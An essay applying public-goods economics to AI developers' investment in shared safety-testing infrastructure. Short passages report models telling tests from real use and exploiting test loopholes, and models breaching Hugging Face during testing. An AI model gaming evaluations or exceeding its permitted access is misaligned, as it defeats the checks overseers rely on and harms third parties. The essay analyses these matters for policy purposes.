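# Do frontier AI developers build too much or too little shared safety-testing infrastructure?

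## What a shared safety testbed is, and how to tell too little investment from too much

A shared safety testbed is a collection of software, test environments or secure facilities for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, which people other than its builder may use for free. Some of the companies that make the most capable AI systems build testbeds and give them away, even to competitors. For example, the developer Anthropic released an auditing tool called Petri and later passed it to a nonprofit. Economists have long worried that whoever pays for a good of this kind gets only part of the benefit, and so buys too little. But a developer can also spend too much, for instance on a fourth tool that does what three others already do. It is an open question which way a developer tends to err when it decides first and others watch. Nobody seems to have modelled this directly,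 so an answer has to draw on general models of shared goods and a handful of real cases.

### Developers, evaluations and the parts of a testbed

Under one definition, from California's Senate Bill 53 (enacted in September 2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

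These companies and outside bodies run safety evaluations on the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as the empirical assessment of a model or system to establish its safety properties, capabilities and risks. An evaluator might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it lies to its user when that would help it finish a task. According to the paper, this work depends on computing power, access to the model, test data, tools that run and score the tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all of this available.

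A testbed can be divided into six parts. Code runs the tests and scores the results. Test scenarios are the situations the code puts a model into, such as a simulated company network with a planted weakness. Computing power runs both the model and the scenario. Secure environments are sealed-off computers where a model can attempt an attack without reaching anything real, or guarded rooms where outsiders can examine confidential material. Sealing off the computers matters because models can attack real systems during a test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Model access ranges from sending questions and reading the answers to inspecting a model's internal workings. Staff write the scenarios, watch the runs and help the users.

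### What many can share, and what runs out

Code costs almost nothing to copy, and one team's use of it doesn't reduce what is available to another. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues make this point in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* about open-source evaluation tools and testing frameworks, which keep their value however widely they spread. The paper adds that these tools, unlike clean air, need people to build and maintain them.

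Computing power, money and skilled people are different, as the same paper notes. An hour of computing used by one tester is unavailable to the next. Staff time is also limited, though less visibly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testing requires safeguards, which take experienced staff to set up, and that developers may lack such staff or be unable to spare them. The outside testers Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Secure environments are even scarcer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

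Test scenarios fit neither group well, because anyone can copy them for free, yet publishing them can ruin them. One way is contamination, where the test questions, or close relatives of them, end up in the data on which developers train later models, so that a high score reflects memory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists contamination among the reasons why test results can overstate what a model does in practice, and Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. The other way is that models can recognize the test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Recognizing a test is presumably easier for a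 model that has seen the scenario before.

Some scenarios work only while they are secret. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp was asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark, told Axios that building it responsibly would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Such a flaw is little use as a test once it is widely known. Builders who want to share scenarios therefore have to choose between sharing them openly and keeping them useful for longer, and they have to keep paying for new ones.

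### Why economists expect too little

A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and that nobody can practically stop others from using. A stable climate is the usual example, and released code comes close. If a testbed runs on the builder's own servers, the builder can refuse people accounts, so economists would class it as a club good until it gets crowded.

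Free-riding means using what others paid for and contributing less as a result. Crowding out occurs when one party's contribution falls as another's rises. Spillover is the benefit to anyone other than the builder. The spillover rate is the share of the builder's benefit that a rival also gets, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Blomquist and colleagues apply these ideas to AI safety as a whole. A company that makes its systems safer pays the full cost, but people who never dealt with it also benefit. Each company or country can therefore do less and benefit from the others' efforts, and if enough of them do, the total effort falls below what would be best for everyone. *Position* (2025), which calls for developers to release small open models for research, takes a similar argument from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who held in 1962 that private parties invest too little in ideas because others can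 copy them.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition rewards safety work that improves a product, such as reducing a chatbot's false statements, because customers notice. It gives little reward for work on rare catastrophes, which wins few customers in the short term. Trout concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply, and cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures opinion rather than a shortfall, and Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance. Still, the distinction between the two kinds of work seems right, and the public-good argument is strongest for the second kind, which includes tests for catastrophic abilities.

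Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge limits to their argument. Safety work often overlaps with work that makes models more capable, so sharing a safety tool may also help a rival build more capable models. And if everyone expects companies to give their safety advances away, companies may make fewer of them. The argument gives reason to presume that safety in general falls short of what is best for society, but it cannot settle whether a particular tool got too much money or too little.

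### Three benchmarks, with numbers

Too little investment means less than the efficient level, which for a shared good is the level at which the last dollar spent brings all users combined exactly one dollar of benefit. In economists' terms, the users' marginal benefits (what each gains from a little more investment) sum to the marginal cost (what a little more costs). The benefits are added together because all the users benefit from the same testbed, whereas for an ordinary good one compares the cost with a single buyer's gain.

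In this made-up example, two developers spend a total of G million dollars on a shared testbed. Developer A gains 6 ln G million dollars from it, and Developer B gains 4 ln G million. The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly, so each extra million spent helps less than the one before. Nobody has measured the real figures.

At any G, one more dollar is worth 6/G dollars to A and 4/G dollars to B. If each were paying alone, A would stop at G = 6, where 6/G = 1, and B would stop at G = 4. The efficient level is G = 10, where 6/G + 4/G = 1. At G = 6, the next dollar is worth about a dollar to A and another 67 cents to B, but A has no reason to count B's gain. If A is the builder, the spillover rate is 4/6, or two-thirds.

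Investing too little or too much in the testbed reduces the two developers' combined gain. After the cost of the testbed, that gain is $13.0 million at the efficient level, G = 10, compared with $11.9 million at G = 6 and $12.1 million at G = 15. Spending 50% more than the efficient level therefore loses $0.9 million, nearly as much as the $1.1 million lost by stopping at 6.

If both choose at the same time and their spending simply adds up, A pays the whole 6 and B pays nothing, since 6 is already more than B would buy for itself. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that this holds generally in his model: the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for everything, and the total is always too small. Crowding out in the model is one for one. If a foundation gave $2 million to the testbed, A would cut its own share from 6 to 4 and the total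 would stay at 6. (A developer that moves first may behave differently, because it can hold back and leave the bill to the other.)

Varian's optimum counts only the contributors. Customers and the public may gain from safer AI too, and then the level that maximises the developers' combined profits, the industry-profit level, parts company with the efficient level. Suppose the public gains a further 5 ln G:

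| Benchmark | Whose gains count | Level without a public gain | Level with a public gain of 5 ln G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at the same time | each developer counts its own | 6 | 6 |
| Industry-profit level | all developers | 10 | 10 |
| Efficient level | developers, customers and the public | 10 | 15 |

A total investment of $12 million is more than the level that maximizes industry profit but less than the efficient level, which also counts the public gain. So a claim that developers invest too much or too little is close to meaningless without a stated benchmark.

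### How contributions combine

So far, only the two developers' total spending has mattered. Varian, building on work by Jack Hirshleifer, calls this case total effort. A testbed also contains the two other cases he describes: weakest link, where only the smallest contribution counts, and best shot, where only the largest does.

The total supply of test scenarios, computing hours and bug fixes is mostly the sum of what each developer contributes. Varian finds that when contributors are identical, the total they provide stays the same as their number grows, while the efficient total rises, so the shortfall grows. If five developers each gained 6 ln G, they would still provide 6 in total, while the efficient level would be 30.

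Secrecy and containment depend on the weakest link. If several developers hold the same confidential test questions, the most careless one determines how safe the questions are. Suppose A and B have the same gains as before, except that the gains now depend on the smaller of their two efforts. B will go no higher than 4, and A has no reason to exceed B. The best level for the two together is 5 each, so the shortfall is modest. The bigger danger is that both settle below 4, because neither gains by raising its effort alone.

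The core software that runs and scores tests is closer to best shot, since most users will pick the best version and ignore the rest. Blomquist and colleagues put research breakthroughs in this class. With the numbers above, best shot is not quite equivalent to total effort, although Varian treats the two as equivalent. If B has already spent 4 on a tool, A cannot improve it by adding 2. A would have to spend 6 on a complete, better tool, and the improvement would be worth only about 2.4 to A. A would rather use B's tool, so the pair could stay at 4. This problem is smaller when the code is open and A can improve B's version, because their contributions then roughly add up.

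### Five signs to look for when budgets are secret

Outsiders can't check any of these levels directly against a real testbed, so they have to rely on indirect signs. The California law makes large developers publish a safety framework, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The required contents, as AGORA reproduces them, don't include spending, and no developer appears to publish what its shared testbeds cost.

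The most basic thing to check is who paid. A single payer with many users is consistent with free-riding, and knowing who paid also helps identify who could end the arrangement. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but a provider's computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. However, outsiders can't tell from the presence of a single payer whether it spent 6 or 16.

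Knowing who uses a testbed helps show how many people's benefits to count and whether those people include rivals. Use is easy to misjudge, though. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks and tools and were credited as co-authors, but Adan and colleagues found no record that these researchers ran any models. Download counts can also mislead because a free tool attracts people who gain very little from it.

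Upkeep, meaning the work of fixing, updating and supporting a testbed after release, is stronger evidence. When a builder stops maintaining a testbed that outsiders still depend on, the cost of upkeep probably exceeds the benefit to the builder, but it may still be less than the combined benefit to everyone who uses it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public money to maintain frontier tests as well as produce them, on a scale that keeps pace with the models. But an abandoned testbed is evidence of under-investment only if someone still needed it, and a test that every model passes may not be worth maintaining.

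Duplicate tools suggest over-investment, at least in best-shot parts, where money spent on the second-best version is largely wasted. The evidence is thin. Adan and colleagues, citing earlier surveys of the field, describe a fragmented ecosystem in which auditors lack shared standards and tools, which could mean overlaps, gaps or both. Some duplication is also useful, because a second test can catch the first one's mistakes and a private test can replace a public one that models have learned.

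Queues and limits on use show that people want more of the scarce parts than the builder supplies. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on its use, and sometimes get days where they once had weeks. Charnock and colleagues warn that such caps can leave evaluators with too few runs for statistically significant results. Such a shortage may not mean under-investment, because the access price, what a user pays the builder, is zero, and some queue would then form even at the efficient level of investment. A cap may also exist for security. Under-investment can also occur without a queue, since an open download never has one, however underfunded it is.

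## Varian's model: a leader who can wait for others to contribute

In the example with two developers, A and B chose their spending at the same moment, and A, which had more to gain, paid for everything. When one developer goes first, the other sees what it has spent before deciding. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, showed in a simple model that going first discourages generosity, because it gives the leader a chance to spend nothing and leave someone else to pay. A journal published the result in 1994, and economists have been testing it in laboratories since.

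### The follower's reply and the leader's choice

We can work out what the leader does by starting with the follower. Suppose A has spent g million dollars. B, which gains 4 ln G, wants total spending of $4 million, so it adds whatever is missing. B adds $3 million if A has spent $1 million, and nothing if A has spent $4 million or more. Economists call this rule the follower's reaction function, and here it is max(4 − g, 0).

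A knows that for every dollar it spends, up to $4 million, B will spend a dollar less, so the total will stay at $4 million. Spending within that range gains A nothing, because it would get the same testbed without paying. Above $4 million, B contributes nothing and A's spending does enlarge the testbed, so A's best choice there is the $6 million it would spend on its own. That testbed is worth $10.8 million to A, which leaves $4.8 million after the cost. If A spends nothing, it gets B's $4 million testbed for free, which is worth 6 ln 4, or $8.3 million, to A, so it chooses to spend nothing.

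The total is therefore 4, compared with 6 when both choose at the same time, and the efficient level is still 10. When A goes first, A is $3.6 million better off and B is $5.6 million worse off, so together they lose about $2 million.

If B goes first, the outcome is the same as when both choose at once. B knows that A will bring any total up to 6, so B spends nothing and A pays. The order matters only when the developer that values the testbed more goes first, and Varian concludes that anyone who wants a large total should make the least interested party move first. He also works out what each party would pay to go first, which in the example is up to $3.6 million for A and up to $5.6 million for B. B would pay more because it would be free-riding on the bigger spender. If developers raced to declare that they had no budget for shared testing, the less interested one would gain more from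 declaring first, and the total would then stay at 6.

Moving in sequence never raises the total in this example, because the total is always what one of the two would build alone, either 6 or 4, and simultaneous choice already gives 6. Varian extends this result to much more general preferences than logarithmic ones. Suppose both parties contribute when they choose at the same time. A's last dollar is then worth exactly a dollar to A, provided B's spending doesn't change. If A instead goes first and withholds that dollar, B replaces part of it, so A saves a dollar and loses less than a dollar's worth of testbed. A therefore gains by contributing less, and the total falls because B replaces only part of the cut.

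### When the leader builds anyway

A waits only because B would build enough to be useful to A. Suppose A gains a ln G and B gains b ln G, with b smaller than a. A's net payoff is a ln a − a if it builds and a ln b if it waits. Building is better when ln a − 1 is greater than ln b, which means b is less than a/e, or about 37% of a. Varian derives this threshold in the 1990 paper. If a is 6, the cut-off for b is about 2.2.

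| B's gain from the testbed | A spends | B spends | Total | Total if both choose at once | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ln G | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 ln G | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 2.5 ln G | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 4 ln G | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 ln G | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The worst follower to have is one that cares just enough to be worth waiting for. When B's valuation rises from 2 to 2.5, the testbed shrinks from 6 to 2.5, although the efficient level has gone up. A leader with an indifferent rival builds three-quarters of the efficient level or more, and a leader with a mildly interested rival may build nothing. In every row the total is below the efficient level, so over-investment by that benchmark cannot happen in this model. (The 37% figure comes from the logarithm, and other curves give other cut-offs.)

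The example also assumes that a developer values a dollar the same however rich it is. Kerschbamer and Puppe (2001), in *Sequential contributions to public goods*, study parties that want more of the shared good as they get richer. In their example, two parties share a total wealth of 1. When the leader holds between 50% and about 71% of it, both contribute and the total stays at 0.25. Just above 71%, only the leader contributes and the total jumps to about 0.35. So a small transfer from follower to leader can enlarge the shared good by 40%, and near the cut-off it makes both parties better off. A developer with tens of billions in revenue presumably doesn't choose its testbed budget this way, but a small laboratory or a nonprofit might.

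### Commitment and the cost of waiting

A's plan works only if A can't contribute more later. Once B has built 4, the next dollar is worth $1.50 to A, so A would like to add 2 more. If B expects that, B will spend nothing and let A pay for the full 6, the same outcome as when they move simultaneously. The leader therefore has to convince the follower that it won't contribute more.

Such a commitment looks difficult for an AI developer, because its rivals know it can start a new testing project in any quarter. It could make its refusal more believable by assigning its evaluation staff and computing power to other work for a year. But a developer that tells governments and customers that testing is vital will struggle to persuade a rival that it would accept a testbed it considers too small. Where commitment fails, the model's predicted total is 6, which is better than 4 but well below 10.

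A also waits only if the delay costs it less than the $3.6 million it gains by waiting. If the delay costs more, A builds 6 immediately. In general, the break-even cost of delay is a(1 + ln(b/a)). This equals A's stand-alone budget when the two developers value the testbed equally, and shrinks to zero as B's valuation falls towards 37% of A's. If B's valuation is 2.5, a delay costing $0.75 million makes A build immediately.

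The first developer whose models reach some dangerous ability may well face a cost of this size. It needs a test for that ability before release, and nobody else needs one yet. If it waits for a rival to build the testbed, it has to either delay the new model or release it with less testing and risk an accident and the blame for it. If a week's delay cost A $10 million in profit, waiting would cost A more than it saved after about two and a half days. The $10 million is only an illustration, because no developer has published a figure for such a cost, but product delays at large companies can easily cost more than a few million dollars.

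The front-runner may also build because B has little use for the test until its own models approach the same ability. B's valuation is therefore low at first and may be below the 37% line, in which case waiting for B to contribute means waiting for B to catch up. For both reasons, Varian's free-riding leader seems a poor description of a developer that is far ahead. It fits better where several developers have similar models, or where the test concerns an ability that none of them expects soon. Varian's model also assumes that B can use whatever A builds, whereas a real developer can keep its test to itself. An urgent need for a test therefore explains why a developer builds one, but not why it would share it.

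### Not knowing what the follower will do

Varian later relaxed the assumption that A knows exactly how much B wants the testbed. When A is unsure, an extra dollar from A enlarges the testbed only if B would not have supplied that dollar anyway. A therefore multiplies the value it would get from another dollar of testbed by the probability that B's own preferred level is below what A has already spent, and it stops contributing when the product equals one dollar.

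Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that B, left alone, would build only 1, and a 25% chance that it would build 8. For any spending between 1 and 8, A's next dollar is worth 0.75 × 6/G, which equals one dollar at G = 4.5, so A spends 4.5. If A were certain that B would build only 1, it would spend 6. The 25% chance that B would build 8 therefore cuts A's spending by a quarter. Varian shows more generally that a leader that would otherwise have built spends less when the follower might turn out to want the good more.

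Uncertainty can also make A spend more. In this example, B would build 2.75 on average. If A knew that B would build exactly that much, it would spend nothing, since that is above the cut-off of 2.2. An uncertain A spends 4.5, because it doesn't want to be left with a testbed of 1. Rivals rarely know each other's plans for safety testing, so a leader may build partly as insurance against a follower that builds nothing.

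### Paying part of each other's bill

Varian also proposes a remedy. Before anyone spends, each developer names the share of the other's spending it will refund. Then both choose simultaneously how much to spend.

Developers offer refunds because they are a cheap way to get a larger testbed. A dollar that A spends itself costs A a dollar, but if A offers B a 10% refund, each dollar that B spends costs A only ten cents. Each developer raises its offer until a dollar spent by the other costs it as much as a dollar it spends itself. In the example, A ends up refunding 60% of B's spending and B refunds 40% of A's, so each dollar costs A 60 cents and B 40 cents, whichever of them spends it. At G = 10 the next dollar is worth exactly those amounts to them, so both stop at the efficient level. A bears $6 million of the cost and B $4 million. Economists call such shares Lindahl prices, meaning that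 each user pays, per dollar, what the last dollar is worth to that user.

Varian proves that this is the only equilibrium once both developers are in the scheme, but both must first agree to join. The scheme leaves A with $7.8 million and B with $5.2 million. If they would otherwise choose simultaneously, A would pay for everything and B would have $7.2 million, so B will refuse to join. If A would otherwise go first and wait for B to contribute, A would have $8.3 million, so A will refuse. In both cases the other developer gains more from the scheme than the reluctant one loses, so it could persuade the reluctant one to join with a one-off payment, but someone would have to negotiate that payment.

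With three or more developers, another problem is that each would like someone else to pay the refunds. In Varian's solution, developer A sets the rate at which B refunds C, B sets the rate at which C refunds A, and so on around the circle. All these versions need honest accounts, and a developer that receives refunds has a reason to book its ordinary product testing as work on the shared testbed, so the others would need an auditor.

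### What students did in the laboratory

Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, tested the prediction on 126 students at the University of Wisconsin, with 42 in each of three games. The students played 14 rounds in pairs that changed every round. Each player could buy units of a shared investment for ten cents each, and both earned money from the pair's total. The player with more to gain would have bought 9 units alone, the other would have bought 8, and the efficient total was 17. Theory predicted that when the player with more to gain went first, that player would buy nothing and the other would buy 8.

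On average, pairs bought 8.55 units when they chose at the same time and 7.15 when the keener player went first. In the last five rounds, the gap narrowed to 7.16 against 6.55. First movers bought 3.1 units on average and followers 4.0, a much more even split than the theory predicted. Even in the last five rounds, only 17% of pairs ended at the predicted outcome. Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka (2018), in *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, cite the experiment as confirming that the total is larger under simultaneous choice, while Andreoni and colleagues themselves find no support for Varian. The averages differ in the direction Varian predicted, but the two players were so alike that the theory predicted a difference of only one unit. The experiment is therefore a weak test of his prediction about the total, though a fairly strong test of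 his prediction about how much each player contributes.

*Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) made the two players less alike to get a larger predicted difference. The subjects were 192 students at the University of Nottingham, 32 in each of six versions of the game, who played 15 rounds with changing partners. Each had 17 tokens per round to keep or put into a shared account. In three of the versions, the keener player would have put in 15 tokens if contributing alone, and the other player 6. The payoffs imply an efficient total of about 23 tokens.

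| Experiment | Who moves first | Predicted total | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and colleagues | nobody | 9 | 8.55 |
| Andreoni and colleagues | the keener player | 8 | 7.15 |
| Gächter and colleagues | nobody | 15 | 14.3 |
| Gächter and colleagues | the less keen player | 15 | 13.3 |
| Gächter and colleagues | the keener player | 6 | 10.2 |

This time, total contributions were 29% lower when the keener player led than when the players chose simultaneously, and the difference lasted to the final rounds. Theory had predicted a fall of 60%. The difference is statistically significant, although it is based on only four independent groups of eight students in each version.

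In the other three versions, Gächter and colleagues reduced the less keen player's returns further, so that this player would have put in only 2 tokens alone. Theory then predicts that the keener player contributes 15 whatever the order, and the average across the three versions was 14.3. Keen first movers contributed nearly everything, and their followers mostly gave nothing. The less keen player's returns were 67% of the keener player's in the first set of games and 59% in the second, and with these payoffs the switch from waiting to building comes at about 62% rather than 37%. The students' totals therefore changed with the order of moves in the first set but not in the second, as theory predicts. This makes a cut-off believable for real testbeds, but its position depends on how fast the value of extra spending falls, which nobody has measured.

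Going first did not increase the leaders' earnings, however. Keen players averaged 1,203 points when they led, compared with 1,289 when players chose simultaneously and 1,293 when they followed. In theory, they should have earned 1,340 by leading.

### Why followers punish a leader who gives little

Leaders gained little because some followers refused to make up for a low first contribution. In Andreoni and colleagues' sequential game, followers who saw the leader buy nothing also bought nothing 31% of the time. Buying the 8 units would have earned the follower 35 cents and the leader $1.14, but buying nothing left both with zero. People also turn down money in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Responders often reject offers below 30% of the sum.

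Unequal earnings alone can't explain this. In their third game, Andreoni and colleagues kept the payoff table but counted only the larger of the two contributions. This best-shot case resembles the core software of a testbed. If the leader bought nothing, the follower faced the same choice as before: accept 35 cents while the leader got $1.14, or leave both with nothing. Yet followers punished only 11% of the time, and by the last five rounds 61% of pairs were at the predicted outcome, where the leader buys nothing and the follower buys 8. Andreoni and colleagues' explanation is that people judge an act by what else the person could have done. A leader who gives nothing when contributions add up has turned down a fair split, but when only the larger contribution counts, splitting the purchase would waste money, so the leader's refusal is easier to accept.

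If developers have the same attitudes, a leader can more safely wait for someone else to build the core software than for someone else to contribute their share of test scenarios or computing hours to a common pool.

Punishing a leader that contributes nothing can also be cheap. In the example with A and B, suppose A spends nothing and B, annoyed, builds 3 instead of 4. This costs A $1.7 million but B only $0.15 million, because B was close to indifferent about spending the last dollars. A leader that expects such a reaction has a reason to contribute.

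Gächter and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on who follows. When the less keen player led and the keener one was predicted to provide everything, followers gave less than was in their own interest in 49% of games. When the keener player led, followers did so in only 9% of games, though this is partly mechanical, since a follower whose best reply is zero can't give less. Few followers in either study rewarded generosity in a lasting way. In Andreoni and colleagues' sequential game, leaders bought 8 or more units 24 times, and the median follower bought none in response. In the Nottingham study, as the students gained experience, they rewarded leaders less often and punished them more often.

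### Leading by example

In Varian's model the follower knows what the testbed is worth. If only the leader knows, a large first contribution is evidence that the testbed is valuable, and the follower may respond by giving more. *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin 1998) studies how a leader can get rational people to follow when it has an incentive to mislead them. A leader that wants others to work hard will always claim that the project is valuable, so they have little reason to believe it. Its own hard work is more convincing because it would lose something by working hard on a bad project.

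For example, suppose two developers each build a different part of a testbed, so that one developer's work doesn't replace the other's. Doing x units of work costs a developer x²/2, so the next unit costs about x. Each unit is worth 2 to each developer if the testbed is good and 1 if it is poor. If both know the testbed's quality, each does 2 units on a good one and 1 on a poor one. Now suppose only the leader knows, and the follower sees the leader's work before starting. A leader who knows the testbed is poor would be willing to do up to about 2.4 units to fool the follower into doing 2. A leader who knows it is good therefore has to do slightly more than that to convince the follower, who then does 2. This raises the total work on a good testbed from 4 units to about 4.4.

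A leader that wants to be believed therefore invests more than it would if everyone knew the facts, which is the reverse of Varian's result. This is still less than the efficient amount, which for a good testbed in this example is 4 units each, or 8 in total. Signaling would push spending above the efficient level only if the leader gained a great deal from being believed, for instance from regulators or customers.

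The evidence on whether people lead by signalling is divided. In an experiment that Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund published in 2005, some donors didn't know the quality of a shared good, and the group could choose the order of giving. According to Itaya and colleagues, theory allowed for an equilibrium in which the informed donor gives first and the uninformed one copies, and the groups mostly chose to give in sequence. Information seems to matter here. In another experiment, with a leader and a follower, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007, *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*) found that followers often reciprocated the leader's generosity, but total contributions were not significantly higher than when both chose simultaneously.

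*Leadership in Teams* tested Hermalin's ideas about signalling in an experiment where the follower could see the leader's effort. Followers worked harder mainly out of reciprocity, to return the leader's effort, and less because they learned about the project from it. In a shared testbed, signalling should stop working once outsiders can try the released tools and judge them for themselves, whereas reciprocity could keep other developers contributing long after that.

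In larger collections of experiments, having a leader raises contributions. Eichenseer (2023), in *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments*, pooled the available studies and found a significant increase. Followers give about 79% of what the leader gives, so leaders benefit less than followers, and few people want the role. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, compared games with and without a leader from the same studies and found a similar effect, which does not fade over the rounds.

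These findings come from different games than the Nottingham results, so the two don't necessarily conflict. In an earlier version of their paper, Gächter and colleagues (2009) explain that in most public-goods experiments, each contributed token is worth the same no matter how many have been contributed, and a selfish player gives nothing whatever the leader does. The leader's contributions can't crowd out anyone else's in such a game, so followers respond to them only out of reciprocity. In Varian's model, the follower has a selfish reason to give less when the leader gives more, so reciprocity raises the follower's contribution only if it outweighs that reason. Some parts of a testbed are closer to the first kind of game and others to Varian's. A hundred extra test scenarios may still be useful after a rival has contributed a hundred, as in the first kind, whereas a second program for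 running them adds little to the first program, as in Varian's model.

Fundraising outside the laboratory looks more like leading by example. The same version of the paper describes a field experiment by List and Lucking-Reiley, in which a campaign that announced it already had 67% of its target received nearly six times as much in later gifts as one that announced 10%. Soetevent found that people in Dutch Baptist churches gave more to outside charities when the collection was taken in an open basket than in a closed bag. But donors to a charity get little back from it personally, whereas a developer that pays for a testbed also wants to use it, which makes another developer's contribution a substitute for its own.

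### From students to firms

The students earned about $13 or £13 for an hour's work, and each decided alone and anonymously. A developer's testbed budget is much larger, and managers who answer to investors would have to justify spending money, or forgoing a useful tool, just to punish a rival. The evidence on whether high stakes remove such behaviour is mixed. Andreoni and colleagues cite one ultimatum-game study that found similar behaviour with $10 and $100, and another in which players with high stakes became less likely to reject unequal offers as they gained experience. The laboratory results probably overstate how far fairness would restrain a free-riding developer.

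Other features of the experiments work in the opposite direction. Both research teams kept changing the pairs so that nobody could build a reputation or take revenge later. A few large developers deal with each other for years, talk to each other and hire each other's staff, so a leader that leaves the funding to others could suffer for it in the next joint project. The students in these two experiments also couldn't choose who moved first. When Itaya and colleagues let participants choose, those with relatively low incomes tended to want to lead and those with relatively high incomes to follow, which their theory had not predicted. The harmful order, in which the most interested party commits first, may therefore not arise at all.

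The experiments test the reasoning with payoffs that are known exactly, which no study of real developers offers. They support a modest version of Varian's result. When the leader is keen on the good and the follower is moderately interested, the total is lower than if both had chosen at once, but the leader still contributes part of it. The experiments can't measure the shortfall for AI developers. In all of these games, the players only shared a good and couldn't lose customers to each other, whereas developers that use the same testbed can.

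## Rivals as users: how much a leader builds when its testbed also helps competitors

If a free testbed lets a competitor release models more cheaply, the competitor may take sales from the developer that paid for it.

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) contains the standard model of this problem. Two firms sell the same product. Each can do research that lowers its production costs, and the other firm gets part of the saving without paying for it. We can apply this model to a testbed that makes it cheaper to clear an AI model for release, although the paper is not about safety testing.

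### A testbed that lowers both developers' costs

Suppose each unit of service costs a developer c dollars, including the staff time, computing power and delay involved in testing. A testbed lowers this cost by x dollars for the leader and by βx for the rival, where β is the spillover rate. For now, only the leader can build one. The two developers then decide how much to sell (quantity competition), and the price settles at a − Q dollars, where Q is their total sales in millions of units.

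In this invented example, a − c is 10, and a testbed that saves x dollars per unit costs x² million dollars (γ = 2 in the original notation). A saving of $1 per unit then costs $1 million, and a saving of $4 costs $16 million.

Once the testbed exists, each developer chooses the sales that maximize its profit, given what the other sells. The leader sells (10 + (2 − β)x)/3 million units and the rival sells (10 + (2β − 1)x)/3 million. Each developer's margin in dollars per unit equals its sales in millions, so its profit before the cost of the testbed is the square of its sales. The leader therefore chooses the x that maximizes

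(10 + (2 − β)x)²/9 − x²

which gives

x = 10(2 − β)/(9 − (2 − β)²).

Each entry in the table is a value of x, the leader's saving in dollars per unit. The industry-profit level is the x that maximizes the combined profit of the leader and its rival. The efficient level is the x that maximizes that combined profit plus the customers' gain, which is Q²/2. The entries were calculated by putting the invented numbers into the model's formulas, and d'Aspremont and Jacquemin don't give these figures.

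| Spillover rate β | Leader's choice | Industry-profit level | Efficient level, given quantity competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.9 | 8.0 |

When the testbed doesn't help the rival, the leader builds to a level of 4.0, above the 2.5 that would maximize the developers' combined profit, because some of its gain comes from taking the rival's customers. The increase earns the leader another $1.25 million and costs the rival $2.25 million, but customers gain $3.9 million from the lower price. So the leader builds too much only from the developers' point of view. When customers' gains are counted too, the efficient level is 5.7.

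When only the leader invests, it builds less than the efficient amount at every spillover rate β. At β = 0, a small increase in the leader's saving reduces the rival's profit at a rate of 2q₂/3 and benefits customers at a rate of (q₁ + q₂)/3, where q₁ and q₂ are the leader's and rival's sales. Their combined gain is (q₁ − q₂)/3, which is positive because the leader sells more. The leader ignores this gain, which grows with the spillover rate because customers gain more and the rival loses less or even gains.

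The efficient level in the table takes the developers' competition as given. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin use a stricter standard, in which a planner also sets how much the firms produce. By that standard, the last column would be 10 in every row.

### Why one-half is the turning point

Each dollar that the leader saves lowers the rival's sales by a third of a million units, and each dollar that the rival saves raises them by two-thirds of a million. If the rival gets half the leader's saving, the two effects cancel out, and the rival sells 3.3 million units and earns $11.1 million however much the leader builds. A leader that ignores the rival's profit therefore builds as much as one that maximizes the two developers' combined profit. Such a leader builds more than that if the rival gets less than half the saving, because the testbed then harms the rival, and less if the rival gets more than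 half, because the testbed then helps it.

The turning point is one-half because the two products are identical. In *Sequencing R&D decisions in a two-period duopoly with spillovers*, Jin, Amir and Amir (2000) let the products differ and find that results depend on the spillover rate divided by the demand cross-slope, which measures how strongly one firm's sales lower the other's price. If an extra sale by the rival lowers the leader's price half as much as an extra sale by the leader does, the turning point falls to one-quarter. For developers that serve mostly different customers, it is close to zero.

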